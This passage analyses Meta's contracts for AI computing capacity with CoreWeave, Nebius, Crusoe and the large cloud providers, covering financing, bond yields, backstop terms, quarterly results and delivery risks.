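CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026, as trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) reported. Its bonds fell too. Intrator tried to reassure investors by pointing to the company's backlog, but the shares and bonds dropped again on October 15. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), which reported the drop, described the sell-off as one of the deepest crises of confidence so far in an AI build-out that relies increasingly on debt. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, called CoreWeave a "canary in the coal mine" for AI investments.

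The yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and a buyer earns that yield only if the company pays in full. Yields that high mean investors see a serious chance of default.

The gap between 16% and the 5.9% on the March loan exists partly because CoreWeave has put valuable chips and contracts into subsidiaries, whose lenders have the first claim on them. Holders of the parent's unsecured bonds have no specific collateral and depend largely on the money the subsidiaries can pass to the parent after making their own loan payments. The more CoreWeave borrows against its best contracts, the less is left to support the unsecured bonds. October's bond prices therefore reflect the parent's risk more than that of the subsidiary behind the March loan.

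CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on November 10. The table sets them beside earlier quarters, in billions of dollars.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.37 | 2.58 | 3.66 |
| Net interest expense | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | 55.6 | 104 | 132.5 |

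Critics point first to CoreWeave's interest costs. In the third quarter, its net interest expense was $846 million, about four times its operating income (profit before interest and tax) of $207 million. Revenue has nearly tripled in a year, but interest still takes almost a quarter of it, so growth alone has not made the debt easier to carry. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

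CoreWeave also has to keep raising money. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, roughly three and a half times the $13 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expects for 2026. It plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion this year, almost three times that revenue. Depreciation on that equipment will reduce operating income for years. If CoreWeave had to refinance a large part of its debt at close to 16%, its interest bill could grow faster than its sales.

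Management replies that the demand is real and already under contract. The backlog grew by $28.5 billion in the third quarter, which implies about $32 billion of new business once that quarter's revenue is added back. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Intrator's claim that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. Chip prices matter for the debt because a main fear about neoclouds is that their chips will lose value before the companies have paid off their loans.

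CoreWeave has also changed how it plans to raise money. It expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Intrator told analysts that customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the capital the company needs in 2027. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields and would borrow less than $5 billion in total over that period. CoreWeave instead planned another loan backed by customer contracts, which it expected to receive an investment-grade rating. The yield discussed in early talks was 7% to 7.5%, about half that of its unsecured bonds, according to Dina.

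The backlog eases doubts about demand more than doubts about how CoreWeave will fund its construction. CoreWeave earns that revenue only after it has built the capacity, so a larger backlog requires more spending up front. If its 2027 capital expenditure only matched the 2026 plan, "most" of it would be more than $19 billion. The expected $9 billion would cover less than half of that $19 billion, even if CoreWeave kept all of it for 2027. The rest would have to come from further prepayments and from Nvidia, which in August announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone and other investors to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia gains from lending or arranging credit because the money buys its chips, but CoreWeave still has to repay whatever it borrows.

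Prepayments are cheaper for CoreWeave than bonds, but they reduce the cash it will receive later, when it has to provide the services. They also shift risk to customers, who become creditors of a company that bond investors distrust.

The proposed new loan is the best evidence for management's case. If lenders provide it at 7% to 7.5%, CoreWeave can still finance contracts with strong customers, and being unable to sell unsecured debt will mainly limit the contracts it can take from weaker ones. But the loan would still cost 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points more than the fixed-rate part of the March loan. The results seem to have reassured investors, since the shares rose 5% to 7% in late trading. CoreWeave looks able to serve its existing customers for now, as long as lenders keep accepting their contracts as security.

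### If CoreWeave could not deliver

The most likely failure is late delivery, which has happened before. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a data center developer had fallen behind schedule. The affected customer accepted later delivery, and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. At the same time, CoreWeave cut its forecast of 2025 capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Such a delay postpones the supplier's revenue and leaves the customer without the chips in the meantime.

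In that case, Meta should not owe fees for capacity that never arrives, because both large orders make payment conditional on delivery. It still risks losing any prepayment, the size of which neither company has disclosed, and having to pay more for the same capacity elsewhere. Meta would normally bear that extra cost itself, because the master agreement bars claims for "cover", the added cost of buying a replacement. CoreWeave redacted the limit on its total liability, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta could recover for other losses. Stricter terms in the order forms could override some of this.

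The March loan partly protects the capacity it finances, because the lenders have committed the money until June 2027. CoreWeave can draw it even if its bonds fall, provided it meets the conditions for each draw. The new Vera Rubin capacity in the $21 billion order is more exposed if CoreWeave has not yet arranged the financing. The loan it planned in November might finance this capacity, since a customer with Meta's credit would help explain the expected rating, but CoreWeave had not named the customer.

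If CoreWeave filed for bankruptcy, Meta might be unable to use its right to terminate and reclaim unused prepayments, because US bankruptcy law generally overrides clauses that end a contract merely because one side has filed for bankruptcy. CoreWeave could instead decide, with the court's approval, whether to keep or reject the contract. Meta might have to wait for that decision while continuing to pay for any service it received.

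A refund might be worth much less than its face value. The master agreement gives Meta no ownership of the servers and no security for its prepayments. Unless an order form provides security, Meta would be an unsecured creditor, ranking behind the lenders who have claims on the chips. It also could not recover the money by withholding payment on later bills. On the hypothetical $10 billion contract with a $1 billion prepayment, $600 million would still be at risk after two years of service.

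Servers that were already running would probably stay on. The March lenders depend on Meta's payments, and Meta pays only for a working service, so switching the servers off would destroy much of the value of the lenders' collateral. Certain adverse events affecting important contracts count as a default on the loan, which gives the lenders a reason to step in early if Meta seems likely to leave. The borrowing subsidiary might also stay out of its parent's bankruptcy, which is partly why lenders use separate companies.

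But the subsidiary probably could not run a data center by itself. It would need staff, software, electricity and a building, some of which probably come from the parent or from landlords the parent has to pay. The lenders could bring in another operator, but CoreWeave may not subcontract the service without Meta's written approval, and a transfer to an outside company would need Meta's consent, which Meta could not unreasonably withhold. Meta could also terminate the agreement if one of its direct competitors bought CoreWeave. That might rule out some of the companies best able to run the machines, because several of the largest cloud providers compete with Meta in AI.

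## Nebius: $3 billion in 2025 and up to $27 billion in 2026

Meta's two contracts with Nebius are worth up to about $30 billion, nearly as much as its $35 billion of orders from CoreWeave. But Meta may never have to pay $15 billion of the Nebius total, because it agreed to buy that capacity only if Nebius doesn't sell it to anyone else.

Nebius is based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq. It separated from the Russian internet company Yandex in 2024, according to the brokerage Webull. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, co-founded Yandex. Nebius rents computing power to the largest technology companies and also to startups and ordinary businesses. It calls its service for this wider market its AI cloud and regards it as its core business. Its revenue grew from $51 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $399 million a year later, according to Kataria (2026). In September 2025, Microsoft became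 the first American technology giant to sign a large contract with Nebius, worth $17.4 billion, according to Oninvest's *Nebius closed a $3 billion deal with Meta*.

### The first contract, November 2025

Nebius (2025) announced its first Meta contract on November 11, 2025, with its third-quarter results. It valued the contract at about $3 billion over five years but gave no signing date.

Morgan Lewis, the law firm that advised Nebius, gives a later date. Morgan Lewis (2026) wrote that it had advised on the contract "in December 2025", but its own notice of December 3 (Morgan Lewis, 2025) mentions that Nebius had already announced the deal. Reports also disagree about the length of the contract. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius inks $3B data center deal with Meta after missing revenue expectations* (2025) gives three years, which would mean about $1 billion a year. Nebius itself gives five years,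 or about $600 million a year.

Volozh wrote to shareholders that Nebius's available capacity had limited the size of the Meta contract, SiliconANGLE reported. Nebius had already promised its New Jersey data center to Microsoft. It planned to install Meta's machines within three months, or by about February 2026. Management expected little revenue from the Microsoft and Meta contracts in 2025, more in 2026 and a full year's revenue from 2027, according to StatementDog's *Nebius Group NV (NBIS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

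### The agreement of March 2026

Four months later, Meta placed a much larger order. Meta and a Nebius subsidiary signed an "Infrastructure Service Agreement" on March 13, 2026, and Nebius announced it on March 16. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes one general agreement with two groups of orders under it, a structure like that of CoreWeave's contract.

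| | Dedicated orders | Backstop order |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $12 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| Who uses the machines | Meta | Other customers, with Meta taking what is left |
| Start | In stages from early 2027 | When Nebius deploys each cluster |
| End | After five years | Five years after deployment |
| What changes the amount | No such right disclosed | Nebius's sales to others |

The dedicated orders resemble Meta's orders from CoreWeave. Nebius will install clusters of GPUs for Meta at several locations, with storage and network connections. Nebius (2026) described the capacity as one of the first large deployments of Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia hardware that CoreWeave is also supplying to Meta. Reuters' *Nebius Signs AI Infrastructure Deals with Meta Worth up to $27 Billion* reports that Nebius will provide the $12 billion of capacity "by 2027", but Nebius says only that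 deliveries will begin in early 2027.

Meta pays lower monthly fees if Nebius delivers late, though Nebius has not disclosed the size of the discount. Meta can therefore be compensated for a delay without having to cancel, which CoreWeave's published master agreement does not offer. The discount reduces Nebius's revenue from the first affected payment onward, so Nebius has a reason to finish Meta's clusters ahead of work that carries no such penalty.

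### Who decides what happens to the other $15 billion

Nebius's filing says that under the backstop order Meta "is obligated to purchase" whatever capacity Nebius has not sold to other customers. The filing first describes this as "access to any unsold capacity", which sounds optional, but news reports also describe an obligation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) says Meta committed to buy capacity that Nebius is building for third parties, and Reuters says Meta will buy it if others do not.

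Nebius holds something close to a put option, a right to sell at a price agreed in advance. Meta must buy the capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to other customers, but it can't insist on having the rest, and would presumably have to compete with other customers for it. Meta's option with CoreWeave, by contrast, was a right to buy, which it used when it wanted more computing.

Suppose, for example, that the backstop covers 150 megawatts and Meta has agreed to pay $20 million a year for each megawatt, or $3 billion a year in total. (The capacity and the price per megawatt are invented, since Nebius has published neither.) Contracts that Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 brought in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). At $25 million, other customers would pay $3.75 billion a year for the same machines,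 so Nebius would sell to them. If the market price fell to $15 million, they would pay only $2.25 billion, and Nebius would earn more by leaving the machines unsold and charging Meta the agreed $3 billion.

The full contract may limit this. Nebius calls selling to third parties its "current intention". The filing mentions no duty to look for other buyers, but Meta's lawyers had an obvious reason to ask for one. Meta is also more exposed if it pays above the market rate, and outsiders can't see its price.

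### Three possible bills

Meta's bill depends on how much of the backstopped capacity Nebius sells to other customers. The table assumes that all the capacity starts at once, that Nebius's sales last the full five years, and that Meta would pay the full $15 billion if Nebius sold none of that capacity. The last column divides the annual bill by $140 billion, the middle of Meta's latest forecast for its 2026 capital expenditure.

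| Nebius sells to others | Meta pays under the backstop | Meta's total bill | Average per year | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0 | $12 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.7% |
| Half of it | $7.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 2.8% |
| None of it | $15 billion | $27 billion | $5.4 billion | 3.9% |

The first contract adds about $600 million a year in each case. Even the largest bill is small compared with Meta's capital spending, which was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Meta spends $2.4 billion in about six days and $5.4 billion in about two weeks.

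An annual fee understates the upfront cost to Meta of buying the same equipment, though. ServerNews reports that revenue from Nebius's recent one- to three-year contracts equals their capital cost after 19 months. At that ratio, the capacity behind $2.4 billion a year would cost about $3.8 billion to build. Meta probably pays less per machine than customers on short contracts, which would mean the capacity costs more than that to build, but the cost must be below $12 billion for Nebius to make a profit. Renting the dedicated capacity therefore lets Meta avoid between 3% and 9% of a year's capital expenditure.

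The table also omits a case that may be more likely than any it includes, in which Nebius rents out machines at first but later can't rent them again. Meta has to buy unsold capacity "for the remainder" of the five years after Nebius first deploys it, which suggests that the obligation covers these machines too. Suppose Nebius sells all the capacity for two years, then loses all those customers and finds no replacements. Meta would pay $2.4 billion a year for the first two years and $5.4 billion a year for the next three, or $21 billion in total. Unless the price falls as the machines age, Meta would be paying the extra $3 billion a year for machines that were already two years old.

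Meta's accounts seem to confirm the main terms. At the end of March, Meta reported a contingent obligation of up to $14.72 billion without naming the supplier, but the amount, length and date all fit Nebius. The total of about $825 billion for September still includes $14.7 billion for this obligation. Nebius's sales in the first six months had apparently not reduced it, perhaps because the clusters were not yet running or because Nebius had sold capacity elsewhere in its network.

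Kataria counts more than $45 billion of long-term agreements for Nebius, including up to $27 billion from Meta. The Microsoft contract, the first Meta contract and Meta's dedicated orders add up to only $32.4 billion, so the $45 billion almost certainly includes the backstop at its full value. If Nebius rents the clusters covered by the backstop to other customers, adding those contracts to the $45 billion would count the same machines twice.

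### What the backstop does for Nebius

A neocloud that builds for hundreds of small customers usually has to order chips before it has signed them all up, and lenders have to guess how many will come. The backstop lets Nebius build for small customers with some of the security of building for one large customer, when a neocloud knows its income before it starts.

Suppose Nebius builds clusters that can earn $3 billion a year and cost $600 million a year to run. If lenders trust the backstop, they can count on $2.4 billion a year being available for loan payments. CoreWeave's lenders in March required cash income of at least 1.15 times the debt payments. Under that requirement, Nebius could pay about $2.1 billion a year, enough to repay a five-year loan of $8.8 billion at 6% interest. Without the backstop, cautious lenders might assume that Nebius would rent out only half of the capacity.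 Running costs would barely fall, leaving $900 million a year, and Nebius could borrow only $3.3 billion on the same terms.

These invented figures slightly overstate the backstop's value, because Meta only has to buy capacity that exists. Lenders would still bear the risk that Nebius builds late or badly. Nebius was planning to borrow against its assets well before March. In late 2025 it expected good terms on this debt because its largest customers had strong credit, according to Cunha (2025), an investor who writes about the company. The backstop extends that advantage to clusters meant for customers whose credit may be much weaker.

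The backstop also helps Nebius sell to other customers. A company with empty machines and loan payments to make usually has to cut its prices. Nebius can wait for a better offer, or accept a one-year contract from a startup, because Meta pays if the startup leaves and no one replaces it. Volozh said the agreement would speed up the "growth of our core AI cloud business". This suggests that the backstop is a large part of the agreement's value, since a contract with one very large customer would not normally be described that way.

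The five-year term also matters for Nebius's profits, because Nebius's forecasts depreciate its computing equipment over five years. A three-year contract leaves two years of depreciation without guaranteed revenue to cover it. The backstop covers all five years, as long as Nebius can require Meta to take machines that earlier customers have given up.

### What Meta gets in return

The announcement suggests that Meta accepted the backstop in exchange for early access to Vera Rubin systems. Nebius said Meta made the additional commitment "in connection with access to" those deployments. Meta may also have received a lower price on the $12 billion of dedicated capacity, though neither company has said so.

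The backstop could turn out to be a cheap way for Meta to pay. If demand for AI computing stays as strong as it was in late 2026, Nebius will sell most of the capacity and Meta will owe little or nothing. Meta also doesn't include the obligation in its total of firm commitments.

The disadvantage is that Meta will probably receive the machines when it wants them least. Nebius will have unsold capacity if demand for AI services has fallen or newer chips have made Vera Rubin unattractive, and Meta might well have spare capacity of its own by then. The backstop is closer to insurance that Meta has sold to Nebius than to a supply of computing capacity. Meta does not know which of the backstopped clusters it will get, or when, so it can plan training runs and new products only around the dedicated capacity.

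Meta can bear the risk of unsold capacity more easily than Nebius can. A bill of $3 billion a year would hurt Nebius badly if it had no customers for the capacity, but it is about 2% of Meta's capital expenditure. Both companies can therefore gain from a deal that moves the risk to Meta, even if both expect the capacity to sell.

### Nvidia's $2 billion investment

Nvidia announced that it would invest $2 billion in Nebius two days before Meta and Nebius signed the March agreement and five days before Nebius disclosed it. The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026) describes the investment as part of a separate partnership. According to Reuters, the investment buys Nvidia 8.3% of Nebius, which values the company at about $24 billion. Nebius's shares rose more than 15% in early trading on news of the Meta agreement.

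No published term connects the two deals, though their timing raises the suspicion that one depended on the other. The same companies were probably negotiating both at once, and each deal makes the other safer. Nvidia invested when Nebius was about to gain $12 billion of firm orders, to be filled with Nvidia's newest systems. By the time Meta ordered, Nebius had just received money and a sign of support from the supplier of its scarcest component.

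Critics of AI financing often worry about circular deals, in which a chip maker gives its customers the money to buy its chips. Part of Nvidia's $2 billion will presumably return to it this way, but the sum is only about 7% of what Nebius plans to spend in 2026, so it can't explain much of Nebius's demand for chips. Meta's promises to Nebius matter more. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unused capacity, and Meta has taken on the same role at Nebius for more than twice that amount.

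### Results in the third quarter of 2026

Nebius published its third-quarter results on November 12, 2026, before Meta's dedicated orders had begun, so the results are evidence of its general ability to build. Revenue was $981 million, including $974 million from the AI cloud, according to 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). The total was nearly seven times the year-earlier figure and 68% more than in the previous quarter. If the first Meta contract was running in full, it contributed about $150 million, or 15% of revenue.

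金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026) reports an operating profit of $50.4 million. Interest of $112.5 million and a one-time cost of $49.5 million for converting debt into shares contributed to a net loss of $37.5 million. Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that excludes depreciation and interest, was $466 million. Depreciation probably accounts for most of the difference between adjusted EBITDA and operating profit, and it will grow quickly as Nebius installs more chips.

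The table compares Nebius with CoreWeave, in billions of dollars.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | 3.66 | 0.98 |
| Operating profit, Q3 2026 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Interest, Q3 2026 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 11% |
| Backlog at the end of September | 132.5 | 38.7 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 37–39 | About 27 |
| That plan as a multiple of 2026 revenue | About 3 times | About 9 times |

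Nebius has a much lighter interest burden but is building much faster relative to its size. Earlier in the year, it planned to spend $20 billion to $25 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. It spent $15.4 billion in the first nine months, so to reach $27 billion it has to spend about $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter, 58% more than in the third.

金融界 reports that Nebius shares fell sharply, although revenue and profit both beat analysts' forecasts. Nebius had told investors to expect 2026 revenue at the bottom of its range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months at $1.96 billion, so Nebius would need only about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $3.0 billion. Its quarterly growth would then slow from 68% in the third quarter to 6% in the fourth. The slowdown is more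 likely due to Nebius not having enough buildings ready than to a shortage of customers, which would be more worrying.

### Whether Meta's capacity is late

Nebius rents some of its data centers from other companies, and several of those companies are behind schedule. Part of the capacity Nebius planned to receive from them in 2026, including the later phases in New Jersey, is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews. Nebius's management said the customer contracts for that capacity remain in force.

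Nebius has not said that the delayed capacity includes Meta's, and most of the evidence suggests that it was meant for Microsoft. The New Jersey data center serves Microsoft's contract. On Microsoft's last earnings call before Nebius's results, finance chief Amy Hood blamed delays at neoclouds for lower-than-planned spending on AI infrastructure, and Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Her remark does not show how much of the $5 billion was related to Nebius.

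The dates also make it unlikely that the delays affect Meta. Nebius planned to finish installing the capacity for its first Meta contract by about February 2026, long before the delays. The dedicated capacity Meta ordered in March was not due to start until early 2027, so capacity that should have opened in 2026 was probably for other customers. The delays could still affect Meta if Nebius wanted a building ready in late 2026 to switch on Meta's machines in January.

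New Jersey is only one of the delayed sites, however, and Nebius has not published a full list. If the same landlords or electrical contractors are working on sites for both Microsoft and Meta, a project that runs six months late may delay the next one. The first clusters under the March agreement are due in early 2027, and Meta will get a discount if Nebius delivers them late.

Four more Nebius sites began to earn revenue during the third quarter. The company has also raised its target for contracted power. In November 2025 it expected to have contracts for 2.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and a year later it had contracts for 4 gigawatts and expected 5. But much work remains between signing a power contract and running a data center. Under the earlier plan, Nebius expected to have connected only 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of the 2.5 by the end of 2026.

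### Paying for 2027

In 2027, Nebius plans capital expenditure of $40 billion to $45 billion and expects revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion. Meta's two contracts would bring in about $3 billion of that revenue if all the dedicated capacity started on January 1. The actual figure will be lower because the capacity arrives in stages.

Management expects customer prepayments, borrowing secured by contracts and the company's own cash to cover 75% to 85% of the spending. ServerNews also reports that Nebius forecasts $17 billion to $20 billion in prepayments alone. The table uses the midpoint of each range to divide the spending roughly by source.

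| Source of money for 2027 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayments | $18.5 billion | 44% |
| Secured borrowing and Nebius's own cash | $15.5 billion | 36% |
| Not yet covered | $8.5 billion | 20% |
| Total capital expenditure | $42.5 billion | 100% |

Across the full ranges, the uncovered part is between $6 billion and about $11 billion. Nebius would have to raise this by selling shares or by borrowing without pledging specific assets. On the day it announced the first Meta contract, it also announced a program to sell up to 25 million shares gradually on the market.

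The prepayments look achievable if demand holds. Nebius expects $10 billion of them in 2026, up from the $9 billion it forecast in the middle of the year. Customers paid 50% to 60% of the related capital cost in advance on qualifying contracts signed in the second quarter, and more than 100% on those signed in the third. Customers willing to pay for machines before Nebius installs them must be finding it very hard to get computing capacity elsewhere.

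Nebius will have to provide the prepaid services later without being paid again. Its forecasts imply $27 billion to $30 billion of prepayments over 2026 and 2027, nearly twice the revenue it expects to earn in those two years. Much of that money is therefore for services in 2028 or later, when Nebius will also be repaying its loans. The filing on the March agreement mentions no prepayment from Meta. If Meta has made one, it faces the same risk as with CoreWeave, that a supplier in trouble might be unable to refund it.

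If Nebius couldn't raise the last $6 billion to $11 billion, it would probably have to delay some of its clusters. It would face a penalty for delaying those it has promised to Meta, so it could instead postpone clusters intended for the wider market, including some that the backstop covers. Meta would owe nothing for the postponed clusters until they were built.

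## Crusoe, Google, Oracle and Amazon: Meta's other suppliers

Meta also gets capacity from Crusoe, Google, Oracle and Amazon. The Crusoe deal is probably the largest of these. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Strikes New AI Computing Deals With Data Center Firm Crusoe* (2026), Meta has contracts for about 1.6 gigawatts at two sites Crusoe is developing, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station (Stan, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, 2026).

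Bloomberg's sources asked not to be named. The price and delivery dates remain undisclosed, according to 杨's article *报道：Meta与Crusoe签署AI算力协议，锁定约1.6吉瓦数据中心容量* on a Chinese financial site.

### What Crusoe has confirmed

Crusoe has confirmed both projects but has not named the tenant. On June 9, nine days before the Bloomberg report, Crusoe (2026) said it had contracts to build five campuses for hyperscalers. Two are in Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and Microsoft. Crusoe did not name the customers for the other three, two in Texas and one in Missouri. 杨 identifies one of these Texas campuses, near Amarillo, as Google's. That leaves one campus in Texas and one in Missouri, which matches the Bloomberg report.

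In July, Crusoe (2026) announced the Childress campus as a 1 GW project for "a leading hyperscale technology company". Meta does not appear to have commented publicly on either site.

The building plans also fit the report. Baxtel's *Crusoe*, an entry in an industry directory, lists three buildings at Childress and puts the first at about 806,000 square feet. At Warrenton, Crusoe plans two data center buildings of about 805,000 square feet (74,786 square meters) each, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026). Crusoe has not published Warrenton's capacity, but if all five buildings share one design and the three at Childress divide 1 GW equally, the two at Warrenton would use about 0.67 GW. The total of 1.67 GW is close enough to the reported 1.6 GW to suggest that Meta has taken all of both campuses.

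### Powered buildings or running computers

Crusoe is more likely to provide Meta with powered buildings for Meta's own chips than with running servers. However, Bloomberg wrote that Meta would buy "computing capacity", which usually means running servers, and Crusoe does rent these out through Crusoe Cloud.

In its June announcement, Crusoe listed the Texas and Missouri campuses among the data centers it develops for hyperscalers, separately from Crusoe Cloud. In its July announcement, Crusoe said that Lancium, an energy company, owns the land at Childress and will secure the grid connection and manage the power supply, while Crusoe will design, build and operate the data center. Crusoe did not mention anyone supplying chips, and it said the arrangement copies the one in Abilene. At the newer Abilene campus, Microsoft owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026).

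The cost of the chips makes it less likely that Crusoe is buying them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Microsoft's 900-megawatt campus at $25.5 billion, so large a sum that it almost certainly includes the chips. At the same rate, 1.6 GW would cost about $45 billion. Investors valued Crusoe at about $30.9 billion in September, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). Crusoe could borrow against Meta's contract, as CoreWeave did, but it would need more than five times CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan.

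If Meta is supplying the chips, Crusoe is its landlord at these sites, even though Crusoe is also a neocloud. This changes what the deal does for Meta in several ways:

- Meta avoids much less upfront spending than it does with Nebius. The chips would probably account for most of the $45 billion, and they would count as Meta's capital expenditure.
- The rent would probably fall under leases that have not yet begun. Meta's total for these grew by $96 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though Meta does not say how much of that, if any, it owes Crusoe.
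- Meta can choose its chips shortly before the buildings open, but it also has to replace them when they age.
- Meta would still own its servers if Crusoe went bankrupt. CoreWeave's lenders, by contrast, have a claim on the servers Meta uses.

Cooling and other equipment would use some of the 1.6 GW, leaving less for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that 672 of the 900 MW at Microsoft's campus will go to computing equipment. The same proportion would give Meta about 1.2 GW for computing equipment.

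### How soon Crusoe can deliver

Stan writes that large AI companies turn to Crusoe when they need capacity faster than they can build it themselves. Crusoe's record in Abilene supports this, since it broke ground there in June 2024 and had power running to the first two buildings within a year.

Childress may take longer. Construction began in July 2026, and Baxtel gives February 2028 as the target for completing the first building, about a year after Nebius is due to deliver its first dedicated clusters to Meta. If Crusoe matched its pace in Abilene, the building could have power by mid-2027, but Meta would still have to install and test its machines. The Crusoe deal therefore does little to relieve any shortage Meta has in 2026 or early 2027.

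Crusoe can save a customer time because it starts work on land, permits and power before construction begins. It obtained a permit for the Warrenton site in January 2026, according to Data Center Map, another industry directory. The Texas grid operator has approved a 1 GW connection at Childress. Meta would need to find a site and go through the same process before it could start building its own campus.

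Other hyperscalers also want these sites. Epoch AI and ServerNews reported that Meta was interested in the second Abilene campus before Microsoft took it.

A Crusoe project in Wyoming shows how a site can change hands before it opens. Bloomberg Law's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026) reported in June that Crusoe had paused work on a 1.8 GW campus there at the request of a customer it did not name. 杨 attributes Crusoe's exit from the project to a breakdown in talks with Google. Crusoe later announced that Google had acquired the site, after Crusoe had chosen the location, obtained the approvals and planned the power supply. Google evidently wanted the prepared site even without Crusoe's construction work. Childress and Warrenton are less likely to change hands this way if Meta has already signed for them, as Bloomberg's sources say.

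### The general clouds

Google, Oracle and Amazon sell a much wider range of services than CoreWeave or Nebius, and they publish even less about their contracts with Meta. The table includes Crusoe for comparison.

| Deal | What Meta gets | Value | Length | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, reported June 2026 | About 1.6 GW, probably without chips | Not published | Not published | Known from unnamed sources; Crusoe confirms the sites but not the tenant |
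| Google Cloud, reported August 2025 | Servers, storage and networking | Over $10 billion, from unnamed sources | Six years | Neither company; known only from unnamed sources |
| Google's AI chips, reported February 2026 | Rented chips | Billions of dollars, from unnamed sources | Several years | Neither company; known only from unnamed sources |
| Oracle, autumn 2025 | Computing for training and running AI models | About $20 billion, from unnamed sources before signing | Several years | Oracle, but not the value |
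| Amazon, April 2026 | Ordinary processors | Billions of dollars, as reported | Several years | Both companies, but not the value |

Meta was already using Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services in August 2025, according to W.Media's *Meta to use Google cloud in US$ 10 billion deal* (2025), which gives no figures for either.

### Google: a cloud contract and a chip rental

The Information, a technology news site, first reported in August 2025 that Meta had signed a cloud contract with Google worth more than $10 billion over six years. Reuters confirmed the main terms with its own source, in a story BNN Bloomberg published as *Meta signs over US$10 billion cloud deal with Google, source says* (2025). AFP, a news agency, gave the same figures from a source close to the transaction, in a story Free Malaysia Today published as *Meta makes huge cloud computing deal with Google* (2025). The matching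 reports make the deal fairly credible, although all three outlets could have spoken to the same person. Meta declined to comment.

The $10 billion over six years averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than a third of the combined annual average for CoreWeave's two large orders. Some of the money may not go to AI chips, because the contract also covers ordinary servers, storage and networking. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly inks $10B+ cloud deal with Google* (2025) suggests that AI chips could account for a sizable share if Meta wants the capacity for AI.

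The second deal is more clearly about AI. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had agreed to rent Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for several years. Meta will use them to train and run its next language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). The evidence is thinner than for the first contract, because The Manila Times' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips* (2026) attributes the news to one person involved in the talks, and both companies declined to comment. The TPU contract might also extend the earlier one or draw on money already promised under it, so adding the two values could count some of the spending twice.

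TPUs give Meta an alternative to Nvidia, whose chips make up the capacity that CoreWeave and Nebius have announced for Meta. Renting is a sensible way to try them, because engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and Meta can test how well its models run on TPUs before it buys any. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* reports that Meta was also considering buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027. It is unclear whether Meta has gone ahead.

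In the same month, Meta also agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and up to $60 billion worth from Nvidia's rival AMD. This suggests that the rental is meant to give Meta several kinds of chip, and perhaps a stronger position when it negotiates with Nvidia, rather than to replace Nvidia.

Google is also a financially safer supplier than a neocloud. It has a large and profitable business outside AI computing, so Meta has little reason to fear that it will run out of money before it delivers. But Google competes with Meta in advertising and AI models, and it needs TPUs for its own products. Meta insisted on a right to leave its CoreWeave agreement if a direct competitor of Meta bought CoreWeave. It still chose to rent from Google, which suggests that it values the chips or the extra capacity enough to accept the risk of relying on a competitor.

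### Oracle: a confirmed contract without a confirmed price

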